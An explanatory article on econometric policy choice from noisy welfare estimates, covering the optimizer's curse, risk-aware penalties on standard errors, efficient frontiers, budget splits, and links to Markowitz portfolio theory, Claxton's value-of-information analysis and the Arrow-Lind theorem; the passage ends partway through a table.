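# Choosing a policy from noisy welfare estimates: penalties for imprecision, lower confidence bounds and regret

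## Choosing from a menu of policies when welfare is only estimated

Policy choice from noisy estimates is a problem in statistics and econometrics. A decision maker must pick one option from a list and wants the one that does the most good, but has only estimates of how much good each would do. Some of these estimates are precise, and others are little better than rough guesses. The obvious procedure is to pick the option with the highest estimate. Econometricians have recently asked whether this is wise when the highest estimate is also one of the least precise. They have also asked whether a rule that penalizes imprecise options would do better, or would at least let the decision maker guarantee something about the result.

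The problem is common. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) counts 517 policy recommendations in 471 empirical papers published in five American Economic Association journals between 2015 and 2025. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) gives a wider range of cases: a planner assigning treatments to different kinds of people, a firm deciding which innovations to fund, an auctioneer setting a reserve price, and a government dividing money among programmes.

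In each case, the policy menu Π is the set of available policies, and π denotes one of them. A single policy can have several parts, as in "sixty per cent of the budget to preschool and forty to job training" or "treat everyone over 50 and nobody else". The welfare of a policy, V(π), is the average benefit it would deliver in the population. It is a fixed number, but the decision maker never observes it.

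In its place the decision maker has an estimate V̂(π) and a standard error s(π), which is the typical size of the gap between estimate and truth across repeated samples. Chernozhukov and colleagues tie the three together in one line:

V̂(π) = V(π) + s(π) × Z(π)

Here Z(π) is a random error that follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. Averages over large samples approximately follow a normal distribution, which makes this assumption more plausible. The errors of different policies are independent if the estimates come from separate studies, and correlated if the policies share data or components, as two ways of splitting the same budget do. Splitting a budget can also make the welfare estimate more precise. For example, if two programmes have independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1, an equal split between them has a standard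 error of about 0.71.

A standard error measures uncertainty about a policy's average effect (estimation risk), not how unequally the policy treats people. A programme that gives half its participants 20 and the other half nothing is risky for anyone who joins, yet a study of a million participants would estimate its average effect with a standard error of about 0.01.

### Picking the highest estimate

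Empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) means choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare, V̂(π), and ignoring the standard errors. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, classes it as a form of "as-if optimization", which means doing what would be best if the estimate were the truth.

Analysts usually judge such a rule by its regret, which is the welfare of the best policy on the menu minus the welfare of the policy chosen. The choice varies with the sample, so they average regret over samples to get expected regret. A state of the world is one full specification of the unknown truths, and a rule's maximum regret is its largest expected regret across all the states under consideration.

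A second tool is the one-sided confidence bound. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in 5 per cent of samples, so V̂(π) − 1.645 × s(π) is at or below the true welfare in the other 95 per cent. The bound is one-sided because the decision maker here worries only about a policy turning out worse than its estimate.

Take a menu of four policies with independent estimates.

| Policy | Estimate (standard error) | 95% lower bound for that policy alone |
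|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 (3.0) | 5.1 |
| B | 9.0 (1.0) | 7.4 |
| C | 7.5 (0.4) | 6.8 |
| D | 6.0 (0.5) | 5.2 |

EWM picks A, but A's lead over B is weak evidence that A is better. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, so if A and B were equally good, A would still lead by 1.0 or more in about 38 per cent of samples. The data do not determine whether A's true welfare is, for example, 8 or 12. If the other three estimates are exactly right, then at 8 B is best and EWM has a regret of 1, while at 12 A is best and a cautious decision maker who chose B has a regret of 3.

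### The optimizer's curse

The estimate of 10.0 for A is also suspect because A was selected for having the highest estimate. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and their estimates are independent and unbiased with standard errors of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the truth by about 1.54 on average, because it belongs to the policy with the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and stressed that it comes from selection, even when every estimate is unbiased.

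Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures along with a short proof. With two equally good policies the average overstatement is 0.56 standard errors, with three it is 0.85 and with four 1.03, so it grows with the menu but ever more slowly. For the proof, let w be the policy with the highest estimate and b the policy that is truly best. Then

V̂(w) − V(w) ≥ V̂(w) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

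The first step holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second because w's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last expression averages zero over repeated samples, since b's estimate is unbiased and the choice of b doesn't depend on the data. So the first expression, the winner's overstatement, averages zero or more.

The curse is worse when the policies' true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler simulated three policies with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and standard errors of 1. When Δ is 0, the chosen policy's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When Δ is 1, the overstatement is 0.54 and the rule picks the best policy 73 per cent of the time; when Δ is 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. (These figures come from their 2007 correction. An error in the original simulation had made the curse shrink much too fast as Δ grew, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.) The curse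 is also smaller when the errors are positively correlated, because an error shared by all the estimates doesn't favour any one policy.

In all these examples the policies have equal standard errors. In the menu above they differ, so the size of the overstatement depends on which policy wins. If A and B were the only options and were truly equal, each would win half the time. When A, the less precisely estimated policy, won, luck would have raised its estimate above the truth by about 2.3 on average. When B won, the average excess would be only about 0.25.

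The winner's curse also makes the simple confidence bound unreliable. Its 95 per cent coverage applies to a policy that the decision maker chose before seeing the data. With ten equally good policies and independent errors, the winner's bound is the highest of ten bounds, and it lies above the true welfare in about 40 per cent of samples. To keep 95 per cent coverage for a policy chosen from the data, the bound needs a multiple of the standard error larger than 1.645 or some other correction for the selection.

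This does not yet show that picking the highest estimate is a mistake. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, writes that the optimizer overestimates what its decisions will yield but does not make bad decisions. In the extreme case of the ten equal policies, the overstatement is 1.54, but regret is zero because every policy is equally good.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) connects the two quantities with an identity. Regret equals the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true welfare, minus the amount by which it exceeds the true welfare of the best policy. The estimate cancels, so regret depends on which policy the decision maker picks and not on that policy's estimate. If A is really worth 8 and B is worth 9, A's estimate of 10 overstates A by 2 and the best available welfare by 1, so regret is 1. A manager who has promised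 the board a return of 10 has reason to care how far the estimate overstates A, even if A was the right choice.

A correction can therefore remove the overstatement without improving the decision. In the example, subtracting 1.54 from all ten estimates makes the winner's estimate right on average but leaves the ranking unchanged. To change the choice, a correction must lower some policies' estimates more than others, as a penalty for imprecision does. It is harder to establish whether changing the choice in this way lowers regret.

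### Where the estimates and standard errors come from

In a randomised trial with one group per policy, the estimate is the group's average outcome, and its standard error is the standard deviation of outcomes divided by the square root of the group's size. Matters are less simple when a policy gives different treatments to different people, or when the data come from ordinary practice, where caseworkers or doctors favoured some people over others. Let X be what the analyst knows about a person, T the treatment that person received and Y the outcome. Let p(t | X) be the probability that such a person received treatment t, and π(t | X) the probability that the policy would assign it. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each outcome by H = π(T | X) / p(T | X) and averages the results. Someone who had one chance in ten of getting the treatment that the policy prescribes, and got it, counts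 ten times, standing in for nine similar people who got something else. The doubly robust score, which Chernozhukov and colleagues use for their trial data, adds a regression g(t, X) that predicts the outcome of each treatment for each kind of person:

ψ = Σₜ g(t, X) × π(t | X) + H × [Y − g(T, X)]

The sum is the outcome that the regression predicts under the policy. The second term corrects this prediction using the regression's errors, weighted as before. The average of ψ over n people is V̂(π), and the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n is s(π). The method is called doubly robust because, in large samples, the average is accurate if either the regression or the treatment probabilities are correct. Outside a randomised trial, both methods also require that, among people with the same X, the treatment each person got was unrelated to how they would have fared under each treatment.

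Rarely tried policies get large standard errors because few people provide evidence about them. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, a trial arm of 900 people gives a standard error of 0.33 and an arm of 100 gives 1. Weighting has the same problem, because dividing by a small p(t | X) gives a few people very large weights, and one odd outcome among them can greatly change the estimate. If nobody of a certain kind ever received the treatment, weighting cannot estimate its effect on them. So a new or unusual policy, often the one a reformer is excited about, tends to have a large standard error, like A on the example menu.

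### From Wald to statistical treatment rules

The general theory of such choices goes back to Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives a short history. Wald proposed that, before seeing the data, the decision maker choose a rule that specifies an action for every possible dataset, and judge the rule by its average performance over repeated samples in each state of the world that seems possible. Some rules can be eliminated because another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Usually many remain, so the decision maker needs a further criterion to choose among them.

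There are three main criteria for choosing a rule. The Bayes criterion picks the rule with the highest average welfare under subjective probabilities assigned to the states. Maximin picks the rule whose expected welfare is highest in its own worst state. Minimax regret picks the rule with the lowest maximum regret.

Maximin, minimax regret and Bayesian criteria can lead to different choices even in a simple problem with no data. Suppose policy B is worth 9 for certain, and policy A is worth either 14 or 6. Maximin chooses B because its worst case is 9, compared with 6 for A. Minimax regret chooses A because A can fall short of the better option by at most 3, whereas B can fall short by 5. A Bayesian chooses A if the probability that A is worth 14 exceeds three eighths.

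Wald favoured the worst-case approach when no prior probabilities were available. Leonard Savage, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), called it "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it could lead to cases where no amount of evidence would change a decision maker's choice. Manski gives an example of this problem, in which a planner knows the success rate of the current treatment and runs a trial of a new one. If the new treatment might be worse, maximin never adopts it, whatever the trial finds. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result for problems in which even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better.

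Minimax regret behaves very differently in Manski's example. If every success rate is possible for the new treatment, the minimax-regret rule comes close to adopting whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate, which is EWM on a menu of two. Established practice is more cautious. Manski cites drug approval in the United States, where a new drug must beat the old one, or a placebo, in a one-sided significance test. This test penalizes the new drug for imprecision, since a promising drug with a small trial fails it, and Manski considers its logic far removed from the problem of choosing a treatment well.

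Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that minimax regret also has a flaw, because adding a policy to the menu can reverse the choice between two others, even if the new policy is not chosen. Savage himself later turned to axioms that support the Bayes criterion. By the 1960s, few researchers other than Bayesians were still working on Wald's programme. Manski suspects this was because the mathematics was too hard and statisticians had come to see their job as estimating and testing.

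The revival in econometrics began with Manski's (2004) *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*. In the paper, a planner uses data from a randomised experiment to decide who gets which treatment in a population whose members differ. Manski called any mapping from the data to such an assignment a statistical treatment rule, and derived bounds on the maximum regret of rules that give each group the treatment with the best average outcome in the sample. Later researchers extended the approach to richer menus of policies under the name empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) and worked out how fast regret shrinks as samples grow.

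Opocher points out a limit of all such results. Expected regret is an average over samples that might have arisen, so a small maximum regret is evidence that the procedure is good, but it doesn't give the policymaker a welfare figure for the particular recommendation. A planner who uses such a procedure to pick A from the example menu still cannot tell the treasury how much welfare to count on.

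## Penalising imprecise policies: the risk-aware rule and the efficient frontier

One way to take imprecision into account is to lower every estimate in proportion to its standard error and then pick the highest result. A risk-aware rule chooses the policy with the highest value of

V̂(π) − k × s(π)

for some k of zero or more. The penalty k is the number of units of estimated welfare that the decision maker gives up to remove one unit of standard error. When k is 0, the rule is EWM. When k is 1, policy A on the example menu, with its estimate of 10 and standard error of 3, gets a score of 7. For a list of separate policies, the rule needs only the estimates, the standard errors and a value of k. Correlations between the errors matter only if they help to set k, as they do when Chernozhukov and colleagues make k the critical value for a welfare guarantee.

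| Policy | Estimate (standard error) | Score at k = 0.25 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 (3.0) | 9.25 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 9.0 (1.0) | 8.75 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 7.5 (0.4) | 7.40 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| D | 6.0 (0.5) | 5.88 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A and B have the same score when 10 − 3k = 9 − k, which gives k = 0.5. B and C have the same score when 9 − k = 7.5 − 0.4k, which gives k = 2.5. So the rule picks A when k is below 0.5, B when k is between 0.5 and 2.5, and C when k is above 2.5. It never picks D, because C has a higher estimate and a lower standard error. A decision maker often doesn't need an exact value of k, since any value between 0.5 and 2.5 leads to B.

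### The frontier as a picture

Put the standard error on the horizontal axis and the estimate on the vertical axis, so that each policy is a point. Policies with the same score c lie on the line

estimate = c + k × standard error

which has slope k and crosses the vertical axis at c. To find the winner, slide a line of slope k upwards until it is about to leave the last point behind. With k = 1, the line stops at B and crosses the axis at 8. This intercept is the value of the criterion, and it has a simple meaning: a decision maker with k = 1 would be indifferent between B and a policy known for certain to be worth 8.

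The segment from C to B has a slope of 2.5, and the segment from B to A has a slope of 0.5. The choice changes at these two values of k. The sliding line stops at C if its slope is above 2.5, at B if its slope is between 0.5 and 2.5, and at A if its slope is below 0.5.

A, B and C form the efficient decision frontier of this menu. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy has an estimate at least as high and a standard error at least as low, with one of the two strictly better. Any rule with a positive k picks from the frontier, because a policy that was better in this way than the one chosen would have had a higher score. EWM can pick a policy off the frontier, because if two policies tie for the highest estimate, it can choose either, even if one is much less precise. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that as k falls towards zero, the choice settles on the most precise of the tied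 policies, so a tiny penalty is enough to break the tie.

The definition treats a lower standard error as an advantage, which is open to question. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, ask why anyone should discard the more variable of two options that look equally good, when its estimate could just as easily be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The frontier shows which trades between estimate and precision are available, but not whether any of them is worth making.

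Lowering k always moves the choice towards higher estimates and larger standard errors, or leaves it where it is. To prove this, suppose the rule picks P when the penalty is k and Q when the penalty is a smaller number j. Each policy has at least as high a score as the other at the penalty where it wins:

V̂(P) − k × s(P) ≥ V̂(Q) − k × s(Q)

V̂(Q) − j × s(Q) ≥ V̂(P) − j × s(P)

Adding the two lines cancels the estimates and leaves (k − j) × [s(Q) − s(P)] ≥ 0. Since k is larger than j, Q's standard error must be at least as large as P's. The second line then gives V̂(Q) − V̂(P) ≥ j × [s(Q) − s(P)], which is zero or more, so Q's estimate is at least as high as P's.

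Chernozhukov and colleagues use a similar comparison with EWM to show that the estimated welfare given up is never more than k times the reduction in standard error. On the example menu with k = 1, choosing B instead of A lowers estimated welfare by 1 unit and the standard error by 2 units.

### Building the frontier from a list

An analyst can find every policy that some k selects without trying values of k one by one. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through the list once, after merging exact duplicates:

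1. Sort the policies by standard error, smallest first. If two have the same standard error, put the one with the higher estimate first.
2. Take the next policy. If its estimate is lower than that of the last policy kept so far, skip it.
3. If at least two policies remain on the kept list, compute the slope from the second-to-last to the new policy, and the slope from the second-to-last to the last. If the first slope is steeper, delete the last policy and repeat this step.
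4. Add the new policy to the kept list and go back to step 2.

On the example menu, the order is C, D, B, A. The algorithm adds C, skips D because its estimate is lower than C's, and adds B. The slope from C to A is 2.5/2.6, or about 0.96, which is less than the slope of 2.5 from C to B, so the algorithm keeps B and adds A.

Step 3 keeps the frontier concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, but it also deletes some efficient policies. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example with three policies, whose estimates and standard errors are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2.5, 3). All three are efficient because each higher estimate comes with a larger standard error. But the slope from the first policy to the third is 1.25, compared with 1 from the first to the second, so the algorithm deletes the second.

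The rule would not have picked the middle policy at any value of k. The middle policy scores at least as high as the first only if 1 − 2k ≥ −k, which requires k to be at most 1, and at least as high as the third only if 1 − 2k ≥ 2.5 − 3k, which requires k to be at least 1.5. The third policy wins when k is below 1.25, and the first wins when k is above 1.25. At exactly 1.25 these two tie at −1.25, and the middle policy scores −1.5. In the picture, the middle point lies below the straight line joining the other two, so a sliding line always reaches one of them first.

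This is a general problem with adding up objectives using fixed weights. Researchers in optimisation call an efficient option "supported" if some set of weights selects it. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that the weighted-sum method can miss unsupported options when the set of choices is discrete. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) gives general proofs of several facts that the field had long taken for granted, including that the weights selecting any given option form a convex set. Each policy is therefore chosen over a single unbroken range of k, if it is chosen at all.

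A decision maker could still have good reason to want the middle policy. If the treasury refuses any policy with a standard error above 2, the middle policy has the highest estimate of those that remain. Chernozhukov and colleagues also give a utility function for which it is the best of the three. So a decision maker with a finite menu should look at all the efficient policies before relying on a single k, and should not assume the algorithm finds them all.

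### Splitting a budget

The dent in the frontier disappears if the decision maker can mix policies. Spending half the budget on the first policy and half on the third gives an estimate of 1.25 with a standard error of at most 2, which beats the middle policy's estimate of 1 with a standard error of 2. If the first and third policies' estimates are independent, the standard error of the mix is 1.58.

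For a budget divided among several programmes, π is the list of shares, which add up to one. Chernozhukov and colleagues take the welfare of a split to be the weighted average of the programmes' returns per unit of money, with the shares as weights. This is most plausible for small changes to a budget, where the returns stay roughly constant. The estimate of a split is the same weighted average of the programmes' estimates. Its standard error is

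s(π) = √(π′Ωπ / n)

where Ω/n is a table, called a covariance matrix, with the squared standard errors of the programmes on its diagonal and the covariances of their errors elsewhere. With two programmes, a share x in the first and a correlation of ρ between the errors, this becomes

s² = x²s₁² + (1 − x)²s₂² + 2x(1 − x)ρs₁s₂

The standard error of a split is the weighted average of the two standard errors when ρ is 1, and it is lower when ρ is lower.

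Suppose programmes A and B from the example menu can share a budget, and their estimates are independent. Then a split that gives A a share x of the budget has an estimate of 9 + x and a standard error of √(9x² + (1 − x)²).

| Share in A | Estimate | Standard error | Values of k that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 10% | 9.10 | 0.95 | none, but the choice approaches it as k grows |
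| 15% | 9.15 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 20% | 9.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 or less |

Putting everything into B is no longer efficient. Moving a fifth of the budget to A raises the estimate by 0.2 and leaves the overall standard error at 1, even though A's standard error is three times B's. At first, moving money to A adds less uncertainty than reducing B's share removes. With these standard errors, moving a little money to A lowers the overall standard error only if the correlation between the two programmes' errors is below one third. The correlation might be higher if one trial compared both programmes with the same control group.

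Allowing splits also makes the choice change gradually. On the original list it jumps from A to B as k passes 0.5, but with splits A's share falls smoothly from 100 per cent at k = 0.33 to 20 per cent at k = 1. Because the standard error of a mix is never above the weighted average of its parts, the frontier has no dents, and each efficient split is selected by some k. The one exception is the split with the lowest standard error, 10 per cent in A, which the rule may approach without reaching. When no programme or combination has a standard error of zero, each positive k has exactly one best split.

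There are infinitely many splits, so the algorithm for lists no longer works directly. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead take a fine grid of values of k, find the best split for each and plot the results. The same method can include upper and lower limits on each programme's share. In their data on American spending programmes, a nearly equal split between the preschool programme Head Start and a college grant has a standard error of about 0.30, compared with 0.47 for Head Start alone.

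The split cannot do better than the best single programme, despite its smaller standard error, because its true welfare is also a weighted average. Suppose B is worth exactly 9. If A is worth 8, putting 20 per cent into A yields 8.8 and has a regret of 0.2, while B alone has none. If A is worth 12, the split yields 9.6 and has a regret of 2.4, compared with 3 for B alone. The split avoids the largest mistakes, but it always has some regret unless the programmes are equally good. Some treatment menus rule out mixing, for example because the law requires that people with the same characteristics get the same treatment, and dents in the frontier can then remain.

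### The comparison with Markowitz

The efficient frontier is familiar from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, asked how an investor should divide money among securities whose future returns are uncertain. He called a portfolio efficient if no other had a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. He rejected the rule of maximising expected return alone because under that rule no diversified portfolio is better than every undiversified one, whereas diversification was, in his words, "both observed and sensible".

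Markowitz also argued that diversification requires more than a long list of holdings. Sixty railway securities are poorly diversified because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Sixty programme estimates that share one control group have the same problem, because an unlucky draw of that group would distort all of them.

The mathematics is nearly identical, but the risk is different. Suppose a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and returns in different years are independent. The standard error of its average return is 4 points after 25 years of data and 2 points after 100 years, but next year's return still has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the average were known perfectly, estimation risk would vanish, but Markowitz's investor would still face the variation in yearly returns.

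More data therefore affects the choice of policy differently from the investor's choice. If every study on the example menu were four times as large and gave the same estimate, all the standard errors would halve and the rule would pick A for any k below 1, instead of only for k below 0.5. With enough data, a risk-aware rule with a fixed k chooses the same policy as EWM, provided one policy is clearly best.

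Markowitz deliberately left estimation out. He divided portfolio selection into two stages, forming beliefs about securities from observation and then choosing a portfolio given those beliefs, and wrote only about the second. Later work in finance added the first stage. Oberoi, Girach and Chakrabarty (2019), in *Can robust optimization offer improved portfolio performance?*, test a criterion that contains both kinds of risk:

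μ̂′x − λx′Σx − δ√(x′Σ_μ x)

Here x is the list of portfolio shares and μ̂ the list of estimated average returns. The second term penalises the variance of returns, using their covariance matrix Σ. The third penalises the standard error of the portfolio's estimated average return, using the covariance matrix Σ_μ of the estimation errors. This third term is the risk-aware penalty, with δ in place of k. It comes from assuming that the true average returns are the worst for the portfolio within an ellipsoidal confidence region around the estimates.

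In an investor's data the two matrices may be almost the same. If all the averages come from the same n independent periods of returns, Σ_μ is Σ/n, so a portfolio with a more variable return also has a less precise estimate, and the two penalties produce the same efficient set. This is consistent with Bernd Scherer's result, reported by Oberoi and colleagues, that allowing for estimation error in this way does not change the efficient set much. But policy estimates usually come from studies of very different sizes, so the spread of outcomes is a poor measure of estimation risk.

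Oberoi and colleagues also recount Mark Broadie's finding that the frontier investors estimate lies above the one they can attain, which is the optimizer's curse affecting a whole frontier.

### Penalising the standard error or the variance

Markowitz subtracted nothing from the expected return. He expected the investor to look at the efficient combinations and pick one. He also noted that an investor who cared about the square root of the variance would still choose from the same efficient set, since whatever lowers one lowers the other. (He called this square root the "standard error", but it is the standard deviation of returns and has nothing to do with sampling.)

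Baumol (1963), in *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*, came closer to the risk-aware rule. He argued that an investment with a large standard deviation can still be relatively safe if its expected value E is high enough. He proposed looking at the floor E − Kσ, where σ is the standard deviation and K a constant. With K = 3, an investment with an expected return of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 has a floor of 14, while one with an expected return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has a floor of 7. Markowitz's definition counts both as efficient, though few people would call the second one safer. Baumol's formula is the risk-aware score applied to the spread of returns.

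A penalty on the variance replaces k × s(π) with c × s(π)². The two penalties differ in several ways, but they produce the same sequence of choices on the example menu. With the variance penalty, A wins when c is below 0.125, B wins from there up to about 1.79, and C wins above that.

One difference is that a standard error is in the same units as welfare, while a variance is in squared units. This makes k a pure number that keeps its meaning when the analyst switches from dollars to cents, whereas c must be divided by 100 to keep the same ranking. The standard-error score is also easier to interpret, because an estimate minus k standard errors has the form of a confidence bound.

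A penalty on the standard error rises by k for each extra unit of standard error, while a penalty on the variance rises by about 2c times the policy's current standard error. The variance penalty is therefore the larger of the two only when the standard error is large. It also shrinks faster as samples grow. If every study becomes 100 times as large, the penalty on the standard error falls to a tenth of its former size, in line with the typical estimation error, but the penalty on the variance falls to a hundredth. A fixed c therefore hardly corrects for imprecision in large samples.

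The variance penalty does have an advantage on finite menus, because it can select some of the policies that lie in dents. In the example with (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2.5, 3), the middle policy wins if c is between 0.30 and 0.33. Policies with equal scores now lie on an upward-curving parabola instead of a straight line, and the parabola can touch the middle point while passing above the other two. Every policy that wins under some penalty on the standard error also wins under some penalty on the variance, but the reverse is true only when the frontier has no dents. If some k selects a policy with standard error s, then c = k/(2s) selects it too, because the parabola through that point never falls below the straight line.

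## Whether a decision maker should care about imprecision

Take a decision maker who values welfare linearly, so that a rise from 8 to 9 counts for as much as a rise from 12 to 13, and who knows nothing about the policies beyond the data. After seeing an estimate V̂(π) with standard error s(π), this person believes that the policy's true welfare follows a normal distribution with mean V̂(π) and standard deviation s(π). Statisticians call such a belief, formed after seeing the data, a posterior. Its mean here is simply the estimate, so

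E[V(π)] = V̂(π)

and the standard error has dropped out. On the example menu, A offers 10 in expectation and B offers 9. A is the better of the two with a probability of about 62 per cent, and choosing B costs 1 unit of welfare on average. For this person the right k is zero, because any penalty large enough to change the choice lowers expected welfare.

The argument assumes that the decision maker values welfare linearly and that the estimate is the best guess of the truth. Most people who defend a penalty reject the assumption of linearity. Bayesian shrinkage, the main alternative to a penalty, is based on the view that the estimate is not the best guess.

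### Choosing on the average alone

Health economists know this argument from Karl Claxton, who used it against the practice of adopting a treatment only when its advantage is statistically significant. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, set out a decision-making approach to evaluating health technologies, and Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2000), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied it to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. They reason that patients must receive one treatment or the other, so nobody can avoid the decision by calling the evidence inconclusive. A mistake costs as much in one direction as in the other, and it is a historical accident which treatment counts as current practice. (Someone who gives unequal weights to wrong adoption and wrong rejection would dispute the symmetry.)

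The donepezil trial lasted only 24 weeks. To estimate the drug's value over 210 weeks, Claxton and colleagues combined the trial with a patient registry and the judgments of 13 clinical experts about how long the effect lasts. They valued a year of life in full health at $50,000. The average net benefit was $1,220 per patient, but the standard deviation of their belief about that average was $2,168. The probability that the drug was worth its cost was 68 per cent, far too low to pass a significance test. They estimated that rejecting the drug for this reason would cost current and future American patients $1,064 million.

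The no-treatment option has a net benefit of exactly zero in this comparison, so a risk-aware rule would adopt donepezil only if k were below 1,220/2,168, or about 0.56. With k at 1.645, the drug's score is about −$2,350.

For Claxton and colleagues, uncertainty matters to a different decision, whether to pay for more research. Let D be the estimated advantage of the leading option divided by its standard error s. If beliefs are normal, learning the truth before choosing would raise expected welfare by

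s × [φ(D) − D × (1 − Φ(D))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at D and Φ is the area to its left. For donepezil this comes to about $390 per patient, and $339 million for the whole patient population. For A against B on the example menu it is 0.82. A risk-neutral decision maker with that menu should choose A and be willing to give up as much as 0.82 units to find out whether A is really better.

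The value of research varies widely between cases. In a companion letter, *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information*, Claxton (1999) compared four stylised technologies with the same expected cost per unit of health. Under one of the letter's two valuations of health, the best further trial was worth, net of its costs, nothing for one technology and $72 million for another. Claxton concluded that regulators waste resources when they demand the same standard of evidence for everything.

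Critics can reply that the decision maker can often wait. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* defends Claxton's rule but notes that a health service can always keep the money and postpone the decision. Claxton and colleagues make an exception for decisions that are hard to reverse or involve large sunk costs. In these cases, according to the tutorial *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024), it may be better to withhold approval until more data arrive.

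Imprecision then matters even to a risk-neutral decision maker. Suppose a new policy would run for ten years, with an estimated gain over current practice of 1 a year and a standard error of 3. Adopting it irrevocably today has an expected gain of 10. Waiting a year for a study that reveals the true gain, then adopting the policy only if that gain is positive, has an expected gain of 1.76 a year for nine years, or 15.9. If the standard error were 0.4, the expected gain from waiting would be only 9.0, and immediate adoption would be better.

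This supports some caution about imprecise policies, but not a penalty set at a fixed multiple of the standard error. The gain from waiting depends on whether a study is coming and how long it will take. If the decision maker could adopt the policy now, run the study anyway and drop the policy if it failed, adopting now would be worth 16.9, more than waiting.

### Spreading the risk over taxpayers

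Claxton's argument takes society to be risk-neutral. Arrow and Lind (1970, reprinted in 2000), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion for a society of risk-averse people. Suppose n taxpayers share a project's net return equally, and the total return has a standard deviation of σ. Each taxpayer's share has a standard deviation of σ/n. For small risks, the amount a risk-averse person would pay to be rid of the uncertainty is roughly proportional to its variance, so it is λσ²/(2n²), where λ measures risk aversion. Adding up over all n people gives

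total cost of risk = λσ²/(2n)

which goes to zero as n grows. Suppose σ is $100 million and λ is 0.0001 per dollar. With a million taxpayers, each bears a standard deviation of $100 and would pay 50 cents to avoid it, for a total of $500,000. With a hundred million taxpayers, the total is $5,000.

*The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind's conclusion that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". The result comes from dividing one risk among many people, so it doesn't require the government to hold many projects whose risks cancel out.

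Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, replied that the conditions for the theorem rarely hold. The government must collect all the benefits and pay all the costs, then distribute the result through taxes. The returns must be statistically independent of people's other income, which is implausible for infrastructure and basic industries. Each person's share must also become negligible as the population grows, which does not happen for public goods, for projects whose size must keep pace with the population, or for projects that benefit a small group. They also showed that taxation can undo the independence. For example, an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes, the farmers pay tax on the increase, and the government then changes tax rates or spending for everyone else.

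These replies apply differently when the risk is estimation risk. There is no reason to expect sampling error in an old trial to move with national income, so the independence condition is easier to defend. The condition about shares is harder to defend, because welfare here is an average benefit per person. If the true average for A is 7 instead of 10, participants get 3 less on average however many there are.

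Even so, estimation error adds little to the risk an individual participant faces. If A's standard error of 3 comes from a trial of 100 people, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 30. Allowing for estimation error raises the standard deviation for one person's outcome from 30 to √(30² + 3²), or about 30.15. A planner who is cautious on behalf of each participant separately therefore has good reason to worry about the spread of outcomes but almost none to penalise the standard error. The case for a penalty requires a planner who is risk-averse about the policy's average or total welfare.

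### Risk aversion about total welfare

Suppose such a person has the normal beliefs described above and maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, which always rises with welfare but more slowly at higher levels, so the step from 8 to 9 counts for more than the step from 12 to 13. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that if the menu is convex, meaning any mixture of two policies on it is also on it, then every best choice is also the choice of a risk-aware rule for some positive k. The result requires a mixture's estimate to be at least the weighted average of its parts' estimates, and its standard error to be at most the weighted average of their standard errors. Budget splits satisfy both conditions.

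The proof starts from the fact that expected utility depends only on a policy's estimate and standard error, rising with the first and falling with the second. Let k be the rate at which estimated welfare must rise with standard error to keep expected utility constant at the chosen policy. If some other policy had a higher score at this k, moving a small share of the budget towards it would raise the estimate by more than enough to make up for any extra standard error. Expected utility would then rise, so the chosen policy could not have been the best.

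Exponential utility, U(v) = 1 − exp(−λv), makes k easy to calculate. For a normally distributed V(π),

E[exp(−λV(π))] = exp(−λV̂(π) + λ²s(π)²/2)

so the decision maker wants the highest value of V̂(π) − (λ/2) × s(π)². This is the variance penalty with c = λ/2. Moving along a curve of constant expected utility, the estimate must rise by λ × s(π) for each small unit of extra standard error, which gives

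k = λ × s(π)

evaluated at the chosen policy. The table applies this to splits of a budget between programmes A and B.

| Risk aversion λ | Best share in A | Standard error | Implied k | Best share in A if every study were four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1.14 | 0.57 | 90% |
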